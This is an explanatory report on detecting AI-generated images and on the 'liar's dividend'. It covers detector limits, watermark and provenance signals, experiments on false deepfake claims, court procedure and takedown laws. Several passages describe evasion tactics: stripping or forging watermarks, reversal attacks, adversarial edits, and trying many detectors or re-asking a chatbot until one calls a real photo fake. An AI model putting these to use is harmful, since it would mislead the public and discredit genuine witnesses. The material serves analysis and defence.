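| SAFE | 50.0% | 57.9% | 51.1% | 56.5% |

Even CNNSpot, which dates from 2020, reached 85% with about 12,700 new training images, so the new generators clearly leave traces that old designs can learn. But much of the gain disappeared on the other collections. On DailyBench, the retrained LTD caught 94% of the synthetic images but also wrongly flagged 90% of the real ones. It treated photographs unlike those it was trained on as synthetic, much as the classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on OpenFake did.

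The retrained detectors had also seen examples from all 26 generators, whereas a platform must detect media from generators that did not exist when it trained its classifier. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) therefore recommends training on older generators and testing on newer ones in order of release. It uses AI-GenBench, which orders 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date.

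Better generators also weaken evidence that people find outside the file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. Several matching photographs of an event may therefore all come from one person using one set of references. Some generators also search the web for accurate landmarks or weather, so a fact-checker who compares the street in a picture with satellite images might find that it matches even though the event never happened.

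### A limit on every detector

As generators improve, their images may become statistically close to real ones. Total variation distance (TV) measures how close. A detector flags some share of synthetic images and some share of real ones, and TV is the largest difference between those shares that any detector can achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of image follow the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

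A detector is one such rule, so its true and false positive rates must satisfy

TPR − FPR ≤ TV

For any false positive rate, the true positive rate can be at most FPR + TV, or 1 if that sum is larger. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, and adding up the area under this limit gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that a text detector's AUC cannot exceed 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI-generated text. Bai, Cheng and colleagues discuss the same bound for images in *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025). If the TV between real and synthetic images is 0.5, the AUC cannot exceed 0.875. If it is 0.2, the limit is 0.68. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch at most 51% of synthetic images in the first case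 and 21% in the second. If 1% of posted images are synthetic, at most 34% of the images it flags would be synthetic in the first case and 17.5% in the second.

A low TV can still allow some confident verdicts. If TV is 0.2 because a fifth of synthetic images contain something that no camera produces, a detector could flag that fifth without ever flagging a photograph. But TV would also be 0.2 if the only clue were a slight smoothness that appears in 60% of synthetic images and 40% of photographs. A detector that flagged every smooth image would then wrongly flag 40% of photographs.

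The inequality also shows how far current detectors are from the limit. MAFDNet caught 87.3% of the synthetic images in AIGI-26 and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real ones, so TV in that collection is at least 0.77. Incidental differences between the two sets of images may account for some of that TV. Gemma 3's results on X in late 2025 imply only that TV is at least about 0.31, but a better detector could raise that minimum. Outdated training explains many current failures better than a fundamental limit does.

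Bai and colleagues argue that a useful difference will always remain. They assume that a generator tends to fill in a picture with likely content, while real scenes do not follow that rule. If the average log-likelihoods differ by Δ, their argument gives

TV ≥ Δ / M

where M is the largest size that the log-likelihood can take. They conclude that detection is always possible. But M can be enormous for an image with millions of pixels, so the guaranteed minimum may be far too small to help a platform. A more practical reason for optimism is that developers compete on how pictures look to people, so they have little commercial reason to remove traces that only software can find.

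### Wear from ordinary sharing

Sharing images can lower the limit on how well any detector can perform. If an app compresses authentic and synthetic images in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions can fall but cannot rise, because any test that works on the compressed copies could also be applied to the originals by compressing them first. The best AUC on the heavily processed images in REALIS, 0.75, requires a TV of only 0.29.

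Changing the file format can also make a detector less accurate. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested detectors on 16 pairings of formats for real and synthetic images. The AUC of one detector, NPR, fell to 0.13 in the worst pairing, which means that when it compared a real image with a synthetic one, it ranked the real image as more likely to be synthetic 87% of the time. Another detector, PROBE, had an AUC of 0.82 in its worst pairing. Better training can therefore solve part of the format problem, although it cannot recover lost detail.

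### Pooling posts from one account

A platform can often examine many posts from the same account. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that this can make detection reliable even if TV is small. If n samples are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance between the two possible collections is

TVₙ = 1 − e^(−nC + o(n))

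C is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) is a remainder that matters less as n grows. The distance therefore approaches 1 as the platform collects more samples. The number of samples needed for a given AUC is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

In the smooth-image example, the clue is right for 60% of individual images. If an account posts only one kind of image, a majority vote over 25 independent images would be right about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

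Chakraborty and colleagues also report that a text detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages instead of one. Pooling evidence from two passages probably doesn't explain such a large gain by itself, because if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81. The researchers trained a classifier on pairs of passages, which may have helped in other ways.

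The argument is harder to apply to images on social media. Many accounts mix authentic and synthetic posts. If someone posts 99 holiday photographs and one fabricated image of an explosion, a vote over the whole account would label the fabricated image authentic. A new account may have only one post. Meta pools scores to judge an account, but even a correct judgment about the account doesn't show whether a particular post is synthetic.

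Posts from one account are not independent either. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples by assuming that they fall into independent groups, such as the topics in a document. But a photographer's lighting and editing style may affect every picture in the account. If the correlation between any two of the account's scores is ρ, then n posts provide about as much information as

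n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 101 posts are worth about five, and adding more posts can never raise the figure above five. The majority vote would then be right roughly 68% of the time instead of 98%.

### Removing and forging evidence

People who want to deceive can remove or forge provenance signals, and they can alter synthetic images so that a classifier accepts them as authentic. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that this second weakness is inherent to one class of detectors. Researchers have measured the effects of deliberate evasion less often than those of ordinary edits. For text, Chakraborty and colleagues found that deliberate rewriting reduced a detector's performance by about 15%, though the detector still did better on longer passages.

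Some people can avoid adding a watermark instead of having to remove one. Wu and colleagues note that users can run open-weight models, such as Qwen-Image 2.1, on their own computers, outside the developer's moderation. The developer then has no reliable way to make them keep a watermark on the output.

Forging an "AI" mark on a genuine photograph can do more damage than removing a mark from a synthetic image, because platforms treat a detected mark as strong evidence and should already treat a missing one as weak evidence. In the previous section's example, finding a SynthID mark had a likelihood ratio of about 235. If forgers put false marks on 5% of the authentic photographs of a disputed event, the ratio for photographs of that event would fall to about 0.235/0.051, or 4.6. The average for the whole platform would hardly change, so its overall statistics would not reveal the problem.

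*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes reversal attacks, which make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. These attacks do not always require forgery. The Decoder describes one scenario in which an attacker makes a minimal AI edit to a genuine photograph. The editing tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but a platform labels it "AI-generated" without showing how little changed. Viewers may then dismiss the original photograph as synthetic.

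False results can cause the same confusion without an attacker. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that politicians had shared five images that Google's detector classified as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. A decoder error, an AI edit that the poster didn't know about, or a forged mark could have produced such a result, and a viewer who sees only the verdict cannot tell which one did.

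### How defenders respond

Platforms can retrain a classifier whenever a new generator appears, as Meta does with posts from its own services. *EvoKnow* (2026) describes a detector that can learn from only ten images per new generator and averages 96.7% accuracy on the generators added. In a longer series of updates, it lost an average of 4.3% on what it had learned earlier. Those generators came from GenImage, a 2023 collection, so the result may not hold for current ones. The platform also needs ten reliably labelled images, which may be hard to get if people use the new generator mainly to deceive.

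Another approach avoids learning from synthetic images. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* introduces SaySee, a detector that uses what a vision-language model already associates with the phrase "AI-generated" and corrects its scores with real photographs. SaySee doesn't need retraining for each generator, but it is still less accurate on images from the latest generators than on standard test sets.

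Defenders can also restrict access to a detector, because an attacker who can query it freely can learn whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a watermark detector to the public. Google at first limited its SynthID Detector to trusted testers, but opened it to the public in October 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector will soon also recognise output from Apple's models. Wider access helps journalists and people whose genuine photographs have been challenged, but as more companies rely on the same watermark, attackers gain more by defeating it.

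Combining signals gives some protection against forgery. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only results that meet a high standard, such as a valid C2PA record or a watermark that leads to one. Forensic investigators could still see weaker signals, including fingerprint matches. To counter misleading labels on minor edits, Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of a picture changed and letting users download its full history. Most platforms in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test removed most C2PA records, so they would have to change how they handle files.

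Requiring two signals makes it harder for someone to pass off a genuine photograph as synthetic, but it also makes evasion easier, because removing either signal is enough. A platform could apply an automatic label only when both signals are present and send posts with just one to a reviewer, if it has enough reviewers.

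## Can people escape blame by calling real footage fake?

Forged AI marks and detector errors can lead viewers to dismiss a genuine photograph, but a person embarrassed by a genuine recording may be able to discredit it just by calling it fake. Researchers call the benefit of such a false claim the liar's dividend. In experiments, these claims helped politicians after written reports of a scandal, but the results for video were mixed. Cases outside experiments are hard to judge because often nobody has established that the recording is genuine, so the denial may be true.

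### The argument for a liar's dividend

The term comes from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI can produce video and audio that people find convincing.
2. Through warnings and news coverage, the public learns that convincing fakes exist.
3. People who know this become readier to doubt recordings in general, including genuine ones.
4. Someone accused on the basis of a genuine recording can therefore call it a deepfake with more credibility than before.
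5. If enough people believe the claim, or are merely unsure, the accused person escapes some of the consequences.

Chesney and Citron conclude that the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get from calling real footage fake, grows in proportion to how well the public is taught about deepfakes. They expect it to grow further because many people already distrust news organisations and people tend to accept information that suits them. A politician's supporters, for example, may welcome a reason to ignore a damaging video. Chesney and Citron also describe a riskier tactic, in which the accused produces an altered recording that seems to contradict the accusation.

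There is little doubt about the first two steps, and there is some support for the third. For example, members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI increasingly call genuine posts AI-generated. The last two steps are predictions about how audiences react, which researchers can test. People denied accusations long before deepfakes existed, so to confirm the whole argument, a study would have to show that a claim of fakery works better than an ordinary denial, and that this advantage grows as people learn more about deepfakes.

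### False claims after written and video reports

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark instead.

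In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely alleged misinformation. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The first drew on remarks such as one by Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed a human rights report by saying "You can forge anything these days". Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

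The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations. In this type of research, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Text, four experiments pooled | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | not significant | not significant |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | not significant | 0.14 |

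After written reports, claims of misinformation reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read such a claim. Blaming opponents worked best on people from the politician's own party (0.28) but also worked on people from the other party (0.17).

Among people who saw videos, only one of the four comparisons showed a significant benefit. The 2021 experiment could have missed a small benefit from the other claims, because each video group had about 400 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.14 standard deviations. The gap between text and video was barely statistically significant in 2021.

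The wording of the denials may explain part of that gap. The politician only had to say that a written report was false, but had to claim that someone had deepfaked a video, which is a more specific accusation and perhaps a less plausible one.

Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the one positive result with video. Participants in 2022 were more aware of deepfakes, with the share who had never heard of them down from 22% to 8%. That would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction, but greater awareness should also have helped the appeal to uncertainty, which still had no significant effect on people who saw the video. The 2022 experiment also used a different survey company and took place just after the US midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger.

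It is also unclear whether the claims worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, which used only text, 44% of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who saw the attack on opponents. Three earlier experiments that compared the claims with silence found no significant change in belief, though participants were asked a vaguer question. Some participants may have believed that the politician made the remark but admired him or her for fighting back.

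Another experiment, also using written reports, compared a claim of misinformation (the appeal to uncertainty) with an apology and a simple denial. The claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. Support after the simple denial was not significantly higher than after the apology, nor significantly lower than after the claim of misinformation. The study therefore shows that lying can win more support than apologizing, but not that awareness of fakes has increased this advantage. Schiff and colleagues note that simple denials may also have become more effective, which they could not test with their data.

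When one experiment added a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, the gain in support disappeared. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 and barely significant. Participants also saw the fact-check immediately, whereas the first Community Note on an AI image typically takes about 12 hours to appear.

### Denying a video or apologising for it

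A smaller German experiment found a much larger benefit for video. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, tested 182 people online in early 2024. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

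| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | First politician, deepfake claim | First politician, apology | Second politician, deepfake claim | Second politician, apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video technically manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by about 1.2 points compared with the apology, or roughly one standard deviation. Schiff and colleagues found an advantage over an apology that was a tenth as large for written reports, although the two studies measured different attitudes.

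The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference from the US video results. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which bears directly on their fitness to lead. The deepfake claim may have protected the politician's reputation, or the apology may have damaged it. Without a group that saw no response, the experiment can't separate the two effects. The same problem affects the ratings of the video, because an apology also confirms that the video is genuine.

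Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that doubts about the video accounted for about 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect, or a sixth. Even that share is uncertain, because people who thought better of the politician may have been more willing to believe the video was fake. The other five-sixths must have come from something else, and the damage that admitting fault does to a politician's standing is an obvious candidate.

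The participants had no prior opinion of the politicians and could not vote for them. This kept party loyalty out of the results, but it also left participants with little to judge by except the clip and the statement. Some of the American participants had probably already seen the videos used in their experiment, which may have made them harder to deny. Viewers may also find it easier to believe that software produced slurred speech than that it invented a clear, offensive sentence.

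The makeup of the sample is a greater concern for the main result than its size. Most of the 182 participants were students, their average age was 30, and the researchers excluded 44 others for careless answers. A sample of this size could reliably detect only fairly large effects, but the main effect was large, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way. The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of trust in the media, which neither this study nor the US comparisons with silence detected.

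Both studies suggest that politicians lose less by lying than by admitting fault. It is still uncertain whether calling a video a deepfake works better than staying silent. Neither study tested audio on its own or repeated claims, which might be less credible. All the participants answered before current video generators arrived, so a deepfake claim may be more persuasive now.

### How credible is an unsigned recording?

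Viewers have good reason to doubt recordings if many of those in circulation are fake. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how much doubt is justified. Their model concerns a political recording that has no signature and that a detector has passed as authentic. Let π be the share of recordings that are synthetic and c the share of genuine recordings that carry a verifiable signature. The model assumes that nobody can sign a fake. The chance that the recording is genuine is then

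credibility = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − FPR) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − FPR) + π(1 − TPR)]

Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus this figure, since that is the share of doubt a guilty person can exploit.

If 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones will miss 30 fakes. The table shows what happens to unsigned recordings as more people sign their genuine footage.

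| Genuine recordings with a signature | Unsigned genuine recordings that pass | Fakes that pass | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| 50% | about 333 | 30 | 92% |
| 90% | about 67 | 30 | 69% |

So wider signing can reduce trust in a genuine unsigned recording even though the recording hasn't changed. Most other genuine recordings are now signed, so fakes make up a larger share of the unsigned group. The liar's dividend for unsigned footage rises from 4% to 31%. To bring it back to 4%, the detector would have to miss only 1% of fakes instead of 10%.

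Darapaneni and colleagues think this is how provenance is supposed to work. People who want others to believe a recording will sign it, and a missing signature will become a warning. They prefer signing to detection because detectors become less accurate as generators improve. But the model also assumes everyone is equally likely to sign, which is unfair to witnesses whose phones can't sign recordings.

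Suppose that 90% of genuine recordings worldwide have a signature, but only 5% of those from a particular war zone do. If the share of fakes and the detector are the same in both cases, an unsigned recording from the war zone has a 95% chance of being genuine. A viewer who used the worldwide signing rate would put the chance at only 69%. The estimate should depend on how likely this particular witness was to sign.

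People who overestimate how common fakes are can also doubt genuine footage too much. If 10% of recordings are fake, a viewer with no detector and no signatures to check should give a typical one a 90% chance of being genuine. If warnings have convinced the viewer that 40% are fake, that figure falls to 60%. This example illustrates Chesney and Citron's education effect, and it suggests that campaigns should tell people how common fakes are as well as how convincing they can be.

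The model leaves out the denial, which is also evidence. In the example without signatures, the odds that a recording is genuine are about 22 to 1. Suppose that people always deny fakes of themselves and deny half of the genuine recordings that embarrass them. A denial is then twice as likely if the recording is fake, so the odds fall to 11 to 1, or a 92% chance that it is genuine. If they instead deny nine in ten of those genuine recordings, a denial barely changes the odds, and the chance stays at 95%. A careful audience should therefore give less weight to denials as lying becomes more common.

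Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that most voters probably do not update their beliefs as the model assumes. A denial may instead do harm by giving people an excuse to ignore a genuine recording they already wanted to ignore. That would fit the US experiments in which support for a politician rose without a clear change in belief.

### What is known about real denials

President Emmanuel Macron's remarks after rioting in France in October 2026 show why a claim of fakery needs careful reporting. Protests over living costs on 17 October led to widespread looting, and US President Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants without providing evidence. Four days later, Macron said people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) reports that he did not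 specify which images he meant or explain how he knew they were false.

Some images of the unrest were fake. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) describes AI-generated pictures of a supposed attack, one of which had more than 3 million views on X by 19 October. The Paris prosecutor's office had no information to support the story. Turcev's fact-check *Cette image aérienne de Paris en feu* (2026) identified an aerial picture of Paris in flames as AI-generated.

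The riots were real. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, a newsletter commentary (Popular AI, 2026), cites Reuters and Le Monde reports of clashes, fires and looting. Macron did not deny the violence, and nothing in these accounts shows that he called a genuine recording fake, so his remarks are not an established example of the liar's dividend. But because he named no images, other people could use his words to dismiss any video of the riots. The commentary suggests that officials who allege fakery should name the clip, explain how they checked it so that others can repeat the check, and correct the claim if it proves wrong.

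Clearer examples come from before realistic generators became widely available. In 2017 Jim Fouts, a US mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes". Schiff and colleagues report that experts had confirmed the recordings. The same year, when asked about pictures of police violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos that dated back to 2012. Strictly, he was alleging miscaptioning. Old photos may well have circulated alongside new ones, but that would not make the new ones false.

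Other disputes fit this pattern less clearly. In Gabon, people alleged that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake, and the allegation helped to prompt a failed coup. Those people were attacking the president, not protecting him. Schiff and colleagues also mention scandals in Malaysia and Brazil in which people still disagreed about whether the videos were authentic, so the denials cannot be counted as lies unless the videos are shown to be real.

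A person can also call a recording fake and be partly right. During India's 2024 election campaign, an edited clip of a senior minister's speech reversed its meaning, as Darapaneni and colleagues describe. The minister could fairly call the clip fake, even though every frame came from a camera. In Texas in 2026, the Senate candidate Ken Paxton instead released an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered remarks based on things Talarico had said, with some of the wording changed. The political scientist Sarah Kreps warned that Paxton might have done better to present the quotes on their own (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). A synthetic version of a real remark gives the speaker a truthful reason to call the video fake, and viewers may then doubt the remark as well.

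Nate Persily of Stanford University told Walker that, in his judgment, the greatest danger from AI-made media is that people will dismiss something real as a deepfake. Walker's article gives no example of a candidate doing this.

### Who has to prove that a video is real?

In a criminal trial, a claim that evidence is fake can cause delay and expense even if the judges reject it. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, calls an objection that evidence may be AI-generated or AI-altered "synthetic doubt". The article concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Videos from social media already play an important part in the court's work, including in a 2017 arrest warrant in its Libya investigation. But Dashti found no ICC ruling on a deepfake objection, so the article uses hypothetical cases,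 such as a commander who says someone cloned his voice to fabricate an unlawful order.

The commander's lawyer can claim in one sentence that the video is fake, but the prosecution may need the original file, the phone, platform records and expert testimony to answer. If every objection led to a full forensic examination, trials would slow down and courts might lose valuable evidence from witnesses who no longer have the original. But a court that ignored objections until someone proved a video fake would be unfair to defendants who can't afford an expert or obtain the file.

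Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court may not place any burden of rebuttal on the accused. So the judges cannot require the commander to prove that the recording is fake. Doubt about whether a video is authentic is also different from reasonable doubt about guilt, because the judges might find one video unreliable and still convict on other evidence.

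Dashti proposes a procedure in three stages, which could work like this for a video of soldiers beating prisoners:

1. The prosecution explains where the video came from, how investigators obtained and preserved it, and why it is reliable. It discloses any Content Credentials, watermarks or platform labels, and any known use of AI to enhance the video.
2. The defence gives a specific reason to doubt the video, such as a watermark from an AI generator or a conflict between the file's editing history and the witness's account. Saying that any video could be a deepfake is not enough.
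3. If the reason is specific enough, the judges decide how much further checking the video needs. They can order disclosure or expert evidence, give the video less weight, or exclude it.

Dashti argues that the second stage does not reverse the burden of proof, because the defence has to explain its concern but not prove it. ICC rules already require the defence to give notice of an alibi, but not to prove innocence. If the defence fails to give a specific reason, it can still challenge the video's weight in the ordinary way. The judges should not reject an objection as too vague if the defence lacks details only because the prosecution holds the original file. The same rules would apply to the prosecution when it challenges a defence video.

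This would stop the emptiest objections, but many genuine war videos have specific flaws that a lawyer could cite. Messaging apps strip metadata, platforms compress files, and witnesses lose phones. Dashti recognises that these innocent changes can become grounds for alleging manipulation. Judges would therefore need to ask whether a flaw is more common in fakes than in other footage from the same place, not just whether the lawyer can name one.

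Dashti applies a similar test to missing Content Credentials, which should count neither for nor against a video unless the device should have produced them or there is evidence that someone removed or contradicted them. This is consistent with the credibility model, because if almost nobody in a war zone signs recordings, c is close to zero and a missing signature changes almost nothing.

A hash can show that a video has not changed since investigators collected it. But a synthetic video can be just as carefully documented from the moment of its upload, so a good record of how a file was handled does not prove that the footage is real. Courts therefore also look for support outside the file, such as satellite imagery, weather records, other witnesses and landmarks that establish the location.

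Outside court, usually no judge can demand a specific reason for calling footage fake. Popular AI points out that a witness may have to defend a recording before anyone discusses what it shows. If a police force calls a bystander's video fake, the bystander may have to find the original file, other footage and a willing expert, while the force only has to repeat its claim.

### When a detector supports a false denial

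A detector that wrongly flags a genuine recording as fake gives a liar what looks like independent evidence. Dashti warns that such errors can occur when authentic footage has been compressed or resized, or when a witness recorded it in difficult conditions. Evidence of international crimes is often noisy, low in resolution and in languages other than English. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same point about elections, where phones at rallies tend to produce compressed, poorly lit footage.

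Suppose a detector checks 300 fakes and 700 genuine recordings. With a false positive rate of 5%, it flags 270 fakes and 35 genuine recordings, so a flagged recording has an 89% chance of being fake. If poor recording conditions raised the false positive rate to 30%, the detector would flag the same 270 fakes but 210 genuine recordings, and the chance would fall to 56%.

People can also try several detectors until one calls a genuine video fake. The best commercial video detector in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 comparison wrongly flagged about 21% of genuine videos. If someone tried ten detectors with that error rate and their mistakes were independent, at least one would flag a given genuine video about 91% of the time. The figure would be lower in practice because real detectors share some weaknesses, but a lawyer who presents a single positive result should still have to disclose every test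 the defence ran. Dashti would also have the judges consider the software's version, threshold, and error rates on similar material. Under that approach, a positive result could justify a closer examination but would not prove fabrication.

Chatbots make this kind of selection even easier because, as the portrait tests showed, their answer about a picture can change when someone asks again with different examples. A person could ask several times and post a screenshot of the one answer that called a real photograph fake and gave a plausible explanation.

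A detector's result, right or wrong, can also shift the burden of proof to the person who posted the picture, as happened to the politicians whose images Google's tool flagged. On X, a Community Note can repeat a mistaken answer from Grok, and if enough users rate the note as helpful, it appears beneath a genuine photograph as a correction.

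## When does the law make a platform decide whether media is authentic?

Whether a platform must decide if media is authentic depends on how the law is written. Some laws require platforms to remove an image whether it came from a camera or a model. Others apply only to synthetic or manipulated media, so someone has to establish where the image came from. A platform may have only hours to respond to a legal demand, while a court can order an expert examination before deciding whether a video is fake. California's narrower rule requires platforms to read the provenance data in a file and pass it on.

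### Intimate images, real or forged

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. Suppose a woman finds a nude picture of herself on a social media site. A former partner may have posted a private photograph, or a stranger may have used a "nudify" app on a holiday snapshot. She, or someone she authorises, sends the site a signed request that identifies the picture, gives contact details and states her good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The site must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

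A woman who asks a site to remove an intimate picture of herself does not have to say whether it is real, and the site does not have to find out. The site therefore avoids a test that classifiers often fail, since a nudified snapshot is an edited photo that still shows her real face. The site still has to judge whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows her and whether she consented, and no detector can determine consent.

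The law leaves some doubt about whether platforms must remove forgeries. Its criminal provisions treat authentic images and "digital forgeries" as separate offences, but its removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a court could therefore conclude that platforms have no duty to remove forgeries. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, states in its guidance for businesses that the Act covers both real images and digital forgeries. The FTC's reading seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. If a court adopted the narrower reading, a site would have to decide whether the woman's picture was real before it knew whether the 48-hour limit applied.

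Prosecutors cannot avoid deciding whether an image is authentic as easily as platforms can. Publishing either kind of image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, but the maximum for threatening to publish one is two years if it is authentic and 18 months if it is forged. An image also counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from an authentic one, so a crude fake might fall outside the offence even if it humiliates the person it shows.

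The Act's duty to remove copies does not clearly require a platform to run the fingerprint search it would need to find cropped or recompressed ones. A cryptographic hash finds only identical files. The FTC suggests that platforms use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, and share the hashes with StopNCII.org for images of adults or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors, so that other sites can block the same files.

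### The incentive to remove

A platform that ignores a valid request risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. If it removes a lawful image by mistake, the Act protects it from liability as long as it acted in good faith and the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" deepfakes after a valid notice, unless the content is clearly lawful.

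A simple calculation shows why that advice makes commercial sense. Let p be the chance that a request is justified, q the chance that the FTC penalises a wrongful refusal, and C the cost to the platform of wrongly removing a post. Removal is cheaper on average if

p × q × $53,088 > (1 − p) × C

If q is 1% and a wrongful removal costs the platform $5 in lost advertising and goodwill, removal is cheaper whenever p is above about 0.9%. A platform that considered only these costs would remove an image even if it thought the request was 98% likely to be unjustified. The real incentive may be weaker, because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", and a platform with a documented reason for refusing might persuade the FTC that it had complied.

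Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service object that platforms may have to remove lawful content and that the person who posted it can't challenge a good-faith decision to remove it. US copyright law, by contrast, lets an uploader contest a removal with a counter-notice. The Act also requires no sworn statement or proof of identity from the person requesting removal, which makes the process easier for both victims and impostors.

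*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the Act's removal system may cover more content than its criminal ban. When the person depicted is an adult, the ban excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. The removal provisions contain neither exception. A news photographer who posts a picture of a naked protest march is probably not committing a crime, but a marcher in the picture could still ask the platform to remove it.

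These objections could reach the courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Those rulings are less relevant to the removal duty, which is the main difference between the federal Act and the state laws. A platform could also argue that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over their users' posts, protects it from FTC penalties. The Act does not address that conflict.

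### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had a year to prepare for the deadline of 19 May 2026. Shortly before it, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of the duty. The FTC (2026) then opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore a valid request or have no process for making one.

The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, according to an FTC press release. In its template for the letters, the FTC alleges potential violations, including the lack of a removal process, and asks each company to contact it within 48 hours. The letters are not formal findings that anyone broke the law. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for people whose removal requests had gone unanswered.

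The campaign group NCOSE, which lobbied for the Act, describes the first seizures of web domains under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. The FTC's steps described here include no fines, and a warning to a nudify company is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a large platform that refused a doubtful removal request.

### Europe's definition of a deep fake

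How an image was made matters more under European law. Under the EU's AI Act, a picture, video or recording is a deep fake if AI made or altered it, it resembles something that really exists or happened, and people would wrongly take it to be genuine or true. The invented footage of Haifa fits this definition, but an old earthquake photograph with a false Haifa caption does not, because AI didn't make or alter it.

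Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. They are exempt if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must disclose that a deep fake is artificial by the time someone first sees or hears it. For evidently artistic or satirical work, they can do this in a way that does not spoil the work.

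Both groups normally know where the content came from, so they don't have to infer it from the pixels. A platform that only hosts other people's uploads is neither a provider nor a deployer of the systems that made them, though it becomes a provider if it offers its own image generator. The definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who generated the Haifa clip for fun would therefore not have to disclose that it was synthetic, but a news company would.

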